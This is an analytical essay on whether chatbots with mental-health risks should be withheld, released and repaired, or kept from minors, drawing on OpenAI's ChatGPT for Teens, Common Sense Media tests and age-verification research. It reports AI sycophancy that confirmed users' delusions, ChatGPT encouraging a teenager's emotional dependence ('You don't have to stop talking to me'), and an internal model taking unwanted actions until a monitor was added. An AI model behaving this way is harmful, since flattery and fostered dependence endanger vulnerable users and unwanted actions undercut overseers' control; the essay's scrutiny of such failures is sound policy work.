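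Knowing that a product will harm some people does not by itself make releasing it wrong. Carmakers, for example, know that people will die in their cars. But a company that knew of a fault cannot claim the harm was a surprise, and it owes the public an explanation of why the harm is worth accepting. The same is true of a product already on sale, which is why Raine could ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o.

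### Lock-in

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users were furious. OpenAI brought the old model back and made the new one more sycophantic, according to Briefly's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*. The following month, Raine asked for GPT-4o to be withdrawn, but OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

Withdrawing a chatbot may also endanger people who have become attached to it. Adler mentions a 35-year-old man who died by suicide when OpenAI shut down the ChatGPT persona he called his "beloved". Frances and Ramos describe what seems to be the same case differently. In their account, a man with severe mental illness came to believe that his chatbot companion had been "killed", attacked his mother and was shot by police. Neither account establishes that a shutdown caused the death. If attachment does make withdrawal dangerous, that is a reason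 to find a chatbot's faults before anyone becomes attached to it.

Supporters often cite social media as a precedent. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told the senators, "We did not act decisively on social media as it emerged". Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, gave the same warning when Common Sense Media (2026) launched a testing institute. Late action can work, though with tobacco it took decades. Senator Dick Durbin recalled at the hearing that a quarter of schoolchildren used tobacco when he began campaigning against it, compared with fewer than 5% now.

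Lock-in also takes time to develop. OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 update within days, before many people could have become attached to it. And before a release, only someone who can block it has leverage. Outsiders have had little leverage, because a chatbot sold without medical claims needs no clearance and its maker usually keeps the test results private. The lawsuits and hearings came after the deaths. The company can block a release, and sometimes does. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved its Astra launch in the autumn of 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But the company also has to consider its competitors. Adler recalls that after the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines in 2025, Altman promised to "pull up some releases". Fear of lock-in is therefore a reason to give someone outside the company the power to block a release.

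### The comparison with drug approval

Frances and Ramos want governments to regulate chatbots as they regulate medicines. In the US, the maker of a new drug must show through laboratory research and then randomised trials that the benefits outweigh the risks before it can sell the drug. Experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review the results, and monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. Chatbots, by contrast, stay on sale while the evidence about them is in doubt. Drug trials also expose people to danger, but the participants are relatively few and have agreed to it, and researchers watch for harm and can stop the trial.

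A chatbot could go through similar stages. Monperrus and Stenqvist propose starting with simulated patients, based on clinical descriptions of psychosis, suicidal crisis, eating disorders and isolation. Clinicians would write the scoring rules, and the test would run for 20, 50 or 100 exchanges to see whether the chatbot's behaviour deteriorated. Because the patients are simulated, nobody can be hurt. Volunteers could then try the chatbot under supervision. For the period after release, *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* recommends a public register, like those for drugs, where patients and families could report injuries. As of February 2026, Monperrus and Stenqvist had not yet checked their simulations with practising clinicians, and they hope to sell the tests to AI companies.

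The comparison with drugs is weakest on speed. A drug is the same molecule from year to year, but the free version of ChatGPT had three default models in six months. Frances and Ramos themselves complain that the FDA's optional process for chatbots is so slow that a product is obsolete by the time it is certified. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) reports that Woebot, a therapy chatbot once available in more than 120 countries, shut down while seeking FDA approval, partly because the agency had not worked out how to regulate it and partly because of competition from chatbots that never applied. Requiring approval for every chatbot would end that unfair competition, but it would not make approval quicker or cheaper.

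Critics of drug regulation make a more general objection, that regulators tend to be too cautious because they are blamed for approving dangerous drugs but hardly at all for approving good ones too late. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified and their families can testify, but nobody can tell which of the people who died before a good drug was approved would have been saved by it. The same could happen with chatbots. Three parents told the Senate about the harm to their children, but the people a withheld chatbot would have helped can't testify, because nobody knows who they are.

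Supporters of withholding can reply that delaying a drug counts as a loss only because trials eventually show that the drug works. General-purpose chatbots have passed no such trial, and *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft explicitly say their chatbots are not mental-health services. A company that disclaims any therapeutic purpose has little basis for arguing that a delay would deprive people of therapy.

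But chatbots may have benefits that nobody has measured yet. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) calls the evidence that chatbots help with mental health "still thin", which doesn't show that they don't help. According to *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, early randomised trials of generative therapy chatbots found significant reductions in symptoms. Those were purpose-built products, so the results may not carry over to ChatGPT. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* calls for trials that compare chatbots with other treatments as well as with a waiting list. For someone whose real alternative is a waiting list, though, the waiting-list comparison is the relevant one. People also use ChatGPT for much besides support, and withholding it would take those uses away too.

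### What "fixed" could mean

No company can give the guarantee that Raine asked for, because a chatbot can produce an unsafe reply that never appeared in testing. A company that had to wait for zero failures would therefore never release one. M3 Global Research, a market-research company, relays a Stanford finding that chatbots failed to respond safely in crises about 20% of the time, compared with 7% for human therapists. The figures are second-hand, but if they are even roughly right, therapists would also fail a standard of zero failures.

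Other demands are easier to meet. Raine said in *Questions for the Record* (2025), his written answers to senators, that ChatGPT should not discuss self-harm with minors at all. A company can measure how often its chatbot does so, though a blunt refusal could leave a frightened teenager with nobody to talk to. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI from teenagers' accounts and told the companies to fix their handling of mental health or "disable these use cases for teen users entirely". It has also demanded that OpenAI limit ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. Both restrictions would end once the company had fixed the problems, but the charity does not give a score that would count as success.

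Nobody else has settled on one either. Monperrus and Stenqvist say there is "no agreed benchmark" for a safe chatbot. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found no reproducible, quantitative way to compare the safety of different companies' chatbots under identical conditions. Someone has to work out what a threshold should measure before it can be used to decide a release.

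The most defensible form of the view is that a company should withhold a chatbot until someone outside the company has shown that it meets a stated threshold. The company or a regulator would have to publish the threshold before the test, so that the company couldn't decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough. The outside check matters because companies have given the public little evidence to judge by. Adler complains that Altman offered little evidence for his claim that OpenAI had mitigated the risks. When OpenAI published figures on suicidal thoughts and psychosis among its users, it left out the earlier figures that would have shown whether anything had improved.

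Common Sense Media's new Youth AI Safety Institute could do some of this checking. It plans to test the AI products that children use most and publish the results, much as independent crash tests do for cars. Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, although the charity says the institute alone controls its standards and findings. Poor results could embarrass a company, but the institute has no power to stop a release. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) recommends that regulators require a safety assessment before a companion app goes on sale, and an assessor would need access to the product while it was still secret.

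A fixed threshold could also backfire when a company wants to update a chatbot that people already use. If the current model falls well short of the threshold and its replacement falls slightly short, blocking the replacement would keep everyone on the more dangerous model. It makes more sense to judge an update by whether it is safer than the current version, and to keep the fixed threshold for new products and features.

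## The case for releasing a chatbot and repairing it in use

People who favour early release doubt that a company can learn everything it needs to know from tests. OpenAI has defended this view for years. Its policy of iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps, watching how people use them and applying the lessons to the next release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" by teaching developers about safety and misuse and giving society time to adapt, and that it also lets people benefit from AI sooner.

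OpenAI was more cautious in 2019, when it initially held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious use. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman calls this "a misplaced worry" and says that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. But a danger that never materialised may still have been worth checking for. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that its account tips it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In *Our principles*, Altman also promises "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing limits as evidence arrives, but he does not say what OpenAI should do when it can get the evidence only by releasing the product.

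### Faults that only use reveals

Before release, developers can test a chatbot mostly for faults they have thought of, in conversations they have imagined. Some faults also depend on what people use the chatbot for. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Testing the model would not have revealed this change, because it was in how people used the chatbot.

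OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a more recent example. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that could interrupt the model, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

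That is a good argument for limited release, but launching a consumer chatbot is very different. An update to ChatGPT can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, and much of what goes wrong happens in private. Even when the company's software detects a problem, detection helps only if someone acts, and the Raine family alleges that OpenAI let conversations continue after flagging them.

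Users' ratings can also mislead a company. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of the April 2025 update. It thinks the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

Most of the people who supply these lessons never agreed to. Supporters of release can answer that a company should try new models on volunteers first, and OpenAI said in May 2025 that it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase. Testing on volunteers would largely meet the objection about consent, but it would do less to show how a chatbot treats people in crisis. They are unlikely to sign up, and a company could hardly recruit them to try a model that might be unsafe.

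A developer can also learn from past use without exposing anyone to the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes real conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, and uses an AI grader to look for faults. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would break OpenAI's rules, and compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real conversations.

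| Subject of the rule | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

*Replies that broke the rule, per 100,000 replies.*

The forecast for emotional reliance, a fault that matters a great deal to lonely users, was too low by a factor of three. Only real use showed how common it had become, which supports release. But across 20 kinds of fault and several models, the median forecast was off by a factor of only 1.5, and making the forecasts did not require exposing users to the new model. A company with years of conversations to replay therefore has a weaker case for releasing a model to learn about it. A company launching its first product has no such record, though Williams and colleagues got rougher but still useful forecasts from a public collection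 of chats. However, replaying single replies cannot show how a person changes over weeks of conversation, and several of the deaths in the lawsuits followed months of use.

### People with no other help

Many people who confide in a chatbot have no professional to talk to. Peart and colleagues cite figures from England, where fewer than half of people aged 16 to 74 with symptoms of a common condition such as anxiety or depression reported receiving medication or therapy. An estimated 1.7 million people were on mental-health waiting lists there in 2025. In a survey of more than 14,000 people about community mental-health services, 42% said their mental health had worsened while they waited. In the US, 157 million people live in areas with a shortage of mental-health professionals.

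Chatbots are also easier to approach. In a British survey, 41% of people who had used one for their mental health gave ease of access as a reason, 24% cited long waits and 24% cited discomfort about talking to friends or family. Kyle MacDonald, who writes about psychotherapy in New Zealand, says in *Why young people are turning to AI for support* (2026) that young people like chatbots because a chatbot answers immediately, does not look shocked and will not tell their parents. He adds in *Can AI Really Help With Mental Health Support?* (2026) that people often turn to one at the very moment they need a response, whereas a clinician may not have an appointment until much later.

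Many clinicians are nevertheless worried. Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. Seven in ten were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental-health support, and 88% raised the lack of clinical oversight. Practitioners' fears may differ from what happens to their clients. Those clients have also already found care, while the argument from access is mainly about people who haven't.

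But having no clinician also makes bad advice more dangerous. A therapist can correct what a chatbot told a patient if the patient mentions it, but someone on a waiting list may have nobody to do that. A bad chatbot may therefore do the most harm to the people who would gain the most from a good one. The figures on unmet need show how many people are in that position, but only trials can show whether a chatbot helps them, and those are still at an early stage.

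### What people would use instead

Someone who loses access to a chatbot still has the problem they wanted to discuss. Supporters of release argue that such people will often turn to something worse, such as a less careful chatbot, or keep the problem to themselves.

Chatbots differ enough that delaying one could leave its users with a more dangerous alternative. Peart and colleagues tested how six models responded when a simulated user mentioned signs of distress in passing during a long conversation. Two Claude models met the standards set by support workers in 59% to 87% of conversations, while GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 3% to 6%. On this measure, a user who had to switch from Claude to one of those four would be worse off, and the reverse switch would leave them better off. The argument from substitution therefore supports releasing a chatbot that is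 safer than its rivals and counts against releasing one that is more dangerous.

Talking to another person is not always an adequate substitute either. Peart and colleagues also cite a study of clinical interviews with a virtual human. Participants who thought it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves than those who thought they were interacting with a person. Some users may tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. There is little direct evidence about what people do when they lose access to a chatbot.

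Almost any company can argue that its rivals are worse. If they all release faulty chatbots for that reason, users' alternatives stay bad and every company can keep making the argument. A law that applied to every company would help, because users who lost one unsafe chatbot could not simply switch to another. Supporters of release can reply that national laws apply only within a country's borders, while people can use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek free online. This limits what a law can achieve, but it does not excuse a company whose product is no safer than the ones it warns about.

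### The choice of an adult

Adults can buy a book of bad medical advice or join a forum full of it, and few people think anyone should stop them. Altman takes a similar view of ChatGPT in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025). OpenAI wants to extend users' freedom "as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". For example, ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks. For teenagers, Altman puts safety before freedom and privacy.

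A month later Altman applied the principle to mental health. He wrote in a post that OpenAI's precautions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had no mental-health problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025). After the post drew wide attention, he added that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and compared its rules to age ratings for films, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is becoming more human again* reports. But by September 2026 OpenAI had repeatedly postponed its adult mode and had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

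The comparison with books and forums is weakened by the fact that a chatbot replies to one person in private and may adapt its answer to what that person already believes. A book has the same text for every reader, and other people on a forum may challenge bad advice. Altman's principle that freedom should stop short of causing harm is also ambiguous, because he does not say whether it covers harm to an adult who knowingly accepted the risk. If it does, adults have little freedom to take risks, and if it does not, the principle would allow a good deal that OpenAI forbids.

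A more serious objection to respecting an adult's choice is that someone who is psychotic or suicidal may be unable to make it. Peart and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Supporters of adult choice can reply that a restriction on everyone would affect more than 400 other people for each person in these groups. But 0.15% of a billion users is 1.5 million people a week. A company could let adults decide in advance, while they are well, how the chatbot should respond if they seem to be in crisis. This would respect their judgement without relying on it during a crisis, but it would work only if the chatbot could recognise the crisis.

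OpenAI also has a financial interest in giving adults more freedom. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) noted that looser rules could help the company sell subscriptions. Mike Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) goes further, arguing that OpenAI's new default for teenagers proves that the company can switch harmful features off and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. The teenage default has tighter limits on self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities, and it bars the chatbot from suggesting that it has feelings for the user.

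Strict limits can block harmless requests, and an adult may reasonably want a franker answer than a 13-year-old should get. A company's argument for release is not wrong just because the company would profit, and OpenAI has sometimes held back a product it could have sold, as it did with Astra. But a company that profits from release needs better evidence than its own assurance that the risks are under control. Adults need that evidence too, because they cannot sensibly accept a risk without knowing how large it is.

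### The cost of waiting for perfection

Research on self-driving cars shows how waiting for a safer product can lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared allowing sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with requiring companies to wait until they were 75% or 90% safer. The authorities already measured the baseline, which was more than 37,000 deaths on American roads in 2016.

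A simplified version of the calculation multiplies the deaths expected without the new cars by the share of driving that the cars do and by how much safer they are. If 37,000 people would otherwise die each year, and the new cars do a tenth of all driving and are 10% safer, they would save 370 lives a year. That number rises as more people buy the cars and as the cars improve with experience, both of which are postponed by a delay.

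In one example from Kalra and Groves's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017), self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If they go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, people adopt them faster, but they save just 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not reduce long-run deaths in any of the 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves examined.

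These results depend on assumptions about how quickly people will adopt the cars and how quickly the cars will improve. Kalra and Groves (2017) make clear in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict either, so whoever runs it has to supply those numbers. Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, though RAND said he had no influence on the work. Kalra thought the right time to release the cars was probably "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry.

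Chatbots do not fit several of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Self-driving cars | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline is known | Authorities count road deaths | Nobody knows how users would fare with their substitutes |
| The product beats the baseline at launch | At least 10% safer | Unknown, and may vary between users |
| The product keeps improving | The model's users assume a rate | Some faults become more common in later models |
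| Fast improvement needs wide release | Kalra and Groves thought the alternative implausible | Developers can learn a good deal by replaying old conversations |

The biggest problem is the lack of a baseline for judging whether a chatbot is safer than what people would otherwise use. If it is safer, delaying its release leads to more deaths, as with cars, but if it is more dangerous, early release does, and the toll rises with every new user. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental-health harms of chatbots. The reviewers concluded that it remained unclear how often faults such as sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

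Self-driving cars are also hard to test without releasing them. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that these cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability, which would take existing fleets decades or centuries. A company can run simulated conversations much faster than it can drive cars, but a simulation cannot show whether a real patient would have been harmed.

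Both of RAND's policies for cars set a safety threshold for release, and even the lower one requires the car to be safer than a human driver. Applied to chatbots, the argument is that a company should not wait for zero failures once its product is safer than the likely substitutes, but someone would first have to show that it is safer.

### When release and repair is defensible

Releasing a chatbot with faults is easiest to defend when serious faults are rare, the company is watching for them, and it can quickly reverse the release. How rare they need to be depends on the number of users and the severity of the harm. OpenAI says its replay method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a billion people each sent one message a week, a fault at that rate would occur 5,000 times a week. That might be acceptable for a clumsy phrase, but not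 for a reply that encouraged suicide.

The company has to look for harm as well as dissatisfaction, because a user may be pleased with a chatbot that has confirmed their delusion. Someone has to review the warning signs and have the authority to act on them.

A rollback protects future users but comes too late for anyone already harmed. It also requires an earlier version to restore, and a company that has just launched its first companion app does not have one.

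Starting with a small group of users limits the damage while the company learns. OpenAI accepts that it may have to restrict some future systems to trusted users or controlled settings if their risks become unacceptable. It could do the same with a new chatbot personality or memory feature, and expand access only after its staff have reviewed enough long conversations. Before the launch, it should decide which findings would make it reverse the release.

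## The case for keeping minors out while adults keep access

As a middle position, a company can restrict a chatbot by age. It keeps minors from using the product, or the parts that endanger them, until it has fixed the failures, while adults keep their access.

The argument from consent is strongest for children, since they cannot consent for themselves. Teenagers may also be easier to harm. When OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026, it justified stricter limits for minors by citing research on how they differ from adults in judging risk, controlling impulses, responding to peers and managing emotions. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advises Common Sense Media's testing institute, thinks teenagers are more sensitive to chatbots that seem to have feelings because, at their age, "feeling understood and belonging are powerfully rewarding". Her remark appears in *ChatGPT's new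 teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026), an article by a member of the institute.

Keeping only minors out also burdens adults less than withholding the product from everyone. Age is easier to establish than whether someone is in crisis, since most adults have a document that shows their date of birth and there is no comparable document for mental health.

### Ending a feature, pausing it or building a separate version

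In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours of chat a day and then reduce the limit. Character.AI promised them ways to make videos, stories and streams with the characters instead. eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, lists these features as still open to teenagers.

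In 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but gave them a separate version.

Whether barring minors from a product makes sense depends partly on what people use it for. Open-ended chat is both the main purpose of a companion app and the source of the danger, so a company can hardly remove the danger without removing the app's main purpose. But a Pew Research Center survey, cited in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), found that teenagers' most common uses of chatbots in general were looking for information (57%) and doing homework (54%). Shutting them out of ChatGPT would end those uses along with the dangerous conversations.

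### How ChatGPT for Teens works

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings for some ChatGPT accounts, not a separate app. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get it automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18.

The software estimates age from behaviour to catch minors who give a false age. OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that an estimate can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection until then, but less than in the teenage version. If the software moves an adult to the teenage version by mistake, OpenAI emails them and prompts them to verify their age.

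By default, the teenage version of ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. It is also not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it is conscious. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said it should not "be the friend of a teen", as quoted in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

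Other protections work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, one sends an invitation and the other accepts it. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice or memory, but can't read the teenager's conversations. Either can end the link at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

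A linked parent can also receive alerts. Software flags messages that suggest serious self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers checks them for signs of acute distress. If they find any, OpenAI contacts the parent by text, email or phone notification. OpenAI accepted in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would sometimes alarm a parent needlessly, and said this was better than staying silent. In August 2026 it also promised alerts about eating disorders, and these began on 10 September.

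### Common Sense Media's test

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute was already testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI announced the new version, so it could repeat its tests afterwards. The resulting report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October 2026, covers more than 4,000 prompts. Testers sent about half between 13 July and 17 August, before the launch, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

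The main test of crisis referrals used 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, so nobody could adjust the standard after seeing the replies. Testers sent the same prompts in both periods from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| What the replies to the 201 prompts contained | Before launch | After launch |
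|---|---|---|
| The name of a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies and could easily be chance, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. The fall in replies that named a hotline is about 20 and is harder to attribute to chance, especially since it was concentrated in a few subjects. On depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, but on substance use it rose from 4% to 58%.

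The institute did not count a trusted adult as a crisis resource. If it had, at least 94% of the replies after the launch would have passed. For many teenagers, a parent who can come into the room is more useful than a phone number. But a teenager who is afraid of the adults at home needs the number, and ChatGPT gave it less often than before.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for self-harm or for restricting food. When a tester posed as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, it declined to help her hide her behaviour from her mother. It also recognised physically dangerous symptoms and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a doctor. Clinicians judged much of the advice in crisis conversations sound, and in some areas better than before the launch.

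After the launch, ChatGPT's replies were about half as long, which can help someone in distress, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts included a question, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. An hour into one conversation about disordered eating, the app prompted the user to rate it.

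The rules about relationships made little difference. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same answer it had given before the launch.

The study can't show that the teenage version caused these changes, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods. Running the same prompts on adult accounts would have helped, since a similar drop in how often ChatGPT gave hotline numbers there would have suggested that the model was the cause. The institute also didn't measure how closely its raters agreed. But parents care less about the cause than about the fact that ChatGPT gave fewer hotline numbers just after OpenAI had advertised stronger protection.

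OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be true, since hotline displays would also rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or mentioned a crisis, even if the chatbot responded less well to each teenager.

### The alerts that did not arrive

To test what would trigger an alert, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account before starting a conversation. Testers posed as four girls in crisis, aged 13 to 17, and spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations that lasted from a few minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

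Parents did receive four alerts during the institute's longer tests, on accounts that had discussed such subjects for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the subject. The institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message was.

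OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes the company as saying that "the bulk" of the tests may have ended before the controls were active. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told NPR that several accounts produced no alerts even after the activation period had passed.

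OpenAI's explanation weakens the institute's conclusion about account history, because the accounts that produced alerts had been both linked and used for weeks. It does not explain why other accounts that had been linked for long enough produced no alerts, but the institute has not said how many of these there were. A fair repeat of the test would link every account a day in advance and vary only its history.

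OpenAI mentioned the three-hour delay on its help pages only after the institute had shown it the draft findings. Until then, a parent who linked accounts because a child seemed to be in danger could reasonably have assumed that the alerts were already on.

### The demand to keep minors off ChatGPT

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. It wants OpenAI to stop marketing the teenage version and to turn off teenagers' access to ChatGPT until independent tests show that the promised protections work.

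It does not object in principle to a teenage version. On launch day, two of its experts, Torney and Radesky, called separate experiences for minors "the right direction" in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They asked how quickly alerts would reach parents and how often they would fail, and warned that unreliable alerts could give parents a false sense of safety. After the tests, Torney told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who took the announcement at face value would expect the chatbot to alert them if their child was in trouble.

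Parents' false confidence in the alerts is a good reason to stop advertising them, but a weaker reason to take ChatGPT away from teenagers, because OpenAI could correct it by telling parents how unreliable the alerts are. The case for removal rests more on ChatGPT's failures to refer users to help. The institute requires a chatbot to respond properly to at least 95% of the prompts that warrant a crisis resource, and ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered a hotline, a professional or a medical resource, both before and after the launch.

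A pass mark is a more precise demand than a call for a safe chatbot. But the institute has not said that it would accept teenagers' return if ChatGPT reached 95%, and it has not compared ChatGPT with what teenagers would use instead. If they moved to a chatbot that scored 60%, the ban would leave them worse off.

### Mistakes about age

A restriction on minors works only if the company can tell which users are minors. The institute tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. They eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

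A seven-day test can't show that the system never works, because OpenAI says an age estimate can take two weeks. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to spend in the adult version, and the testers saw no sign of the interim protections OpenAI describes.

OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately looks for several signals before deciding a user's age. A single signal can mislead, since an adult might write "I am 13" in a story or a parent might paste in a child's message. But mistaking a child for an adult is the more serious error, because the child may go without protection during a crisis, while an adult mistaken for a teenager loses some freedom until they verify their age. That is a reason to move an account to the teenage version on fairly weak evidence, and OpenAI has promised to choose the safer version when it is unsure.

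Researchers have had trouble with every kind of evidence about age:

| Evidence | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Writing | An AI classifier missed 26% of the Reddit posts labelled as teenagers' in a sample of 1,000. About 5% of the posts it attributed to teenagers were not labelled as theirs. |
| Face | In 2024 the best algorithms misjudged teenagers' ages by three to five years on average. |
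| Voice | In 756 attempts with children's voices, Gemini wrongly answered that the speaker was over 18 about 6% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron about 9%. |

The figures on writing come from Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, who used the classifier to collect posts for a study and could not verify anyone's age. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) reports the figures on faces, from a US government laboratory. An error of the size it reports could make a 17-year-old look 20 or 14.

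*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) also shows that how well an age check keeps children out can depend heavily on what a company does when its software gives no answer. In the voice test, GPT-4o refused to judge any of the voices. A company that treated every refusal as a sign of a child would let no child through as an adult, but treating every refusal as a sign of an adult would let every child through.

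OpenAI has not published error rates for its age-prediction system, which uses far more information than a single post. The product has a billion weekly users, so even a 1% error rate among adults would put millions of them into the teenage version.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) warns against taking high-stakes automatic action based only on an age estimate from conversation, and recommends human review and a right to appeal in uncertain cases. Moving someone to a teenage version with a quick appeal comes close to that standard, but closing an account on the same evidence does not, because an adult mistaken for a minor loses access entirely. A company that wants to exclude minors therefore needs stronger proof of age than one that only wants to give them a different version.

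### What proof of age costs adults

OpenAI sends adults who dispute its estimate of their age to Persona, a company that verifies age using a selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

Under OpenAI's system, most adults never need to prove their age. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep minors out and to treat anyone who has not verified that they are an adult as a minor. Every adult would then have to prove their age to use ChatGPT. Some have no suitable document. Others may not want to show one to a service in which they discuss an illness or an abusive partner, even if a separate company does the checking. These adults would lose the access that the middle position is meant to preserve.

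Estimating age from a selfie is less intrusive than checking a passport, but *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* reports that facial estimates tend to be least accurate for teenagers and young adults, who are closest to the age limit. A 19-year-old is therefore more likely than a 40-year-old to have to produce a document. The paper also warns that compulsory age checks would encourage companies to analyse people's biometric data.

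Age prediction doesn't require identity documents, but it still intrudes on privacy because the company has to analyse what users talk about and when, even if they never agreed to an age check. An adult who objects can stop the analysis by verifying their age with Persona, but they then have to give up other private information.

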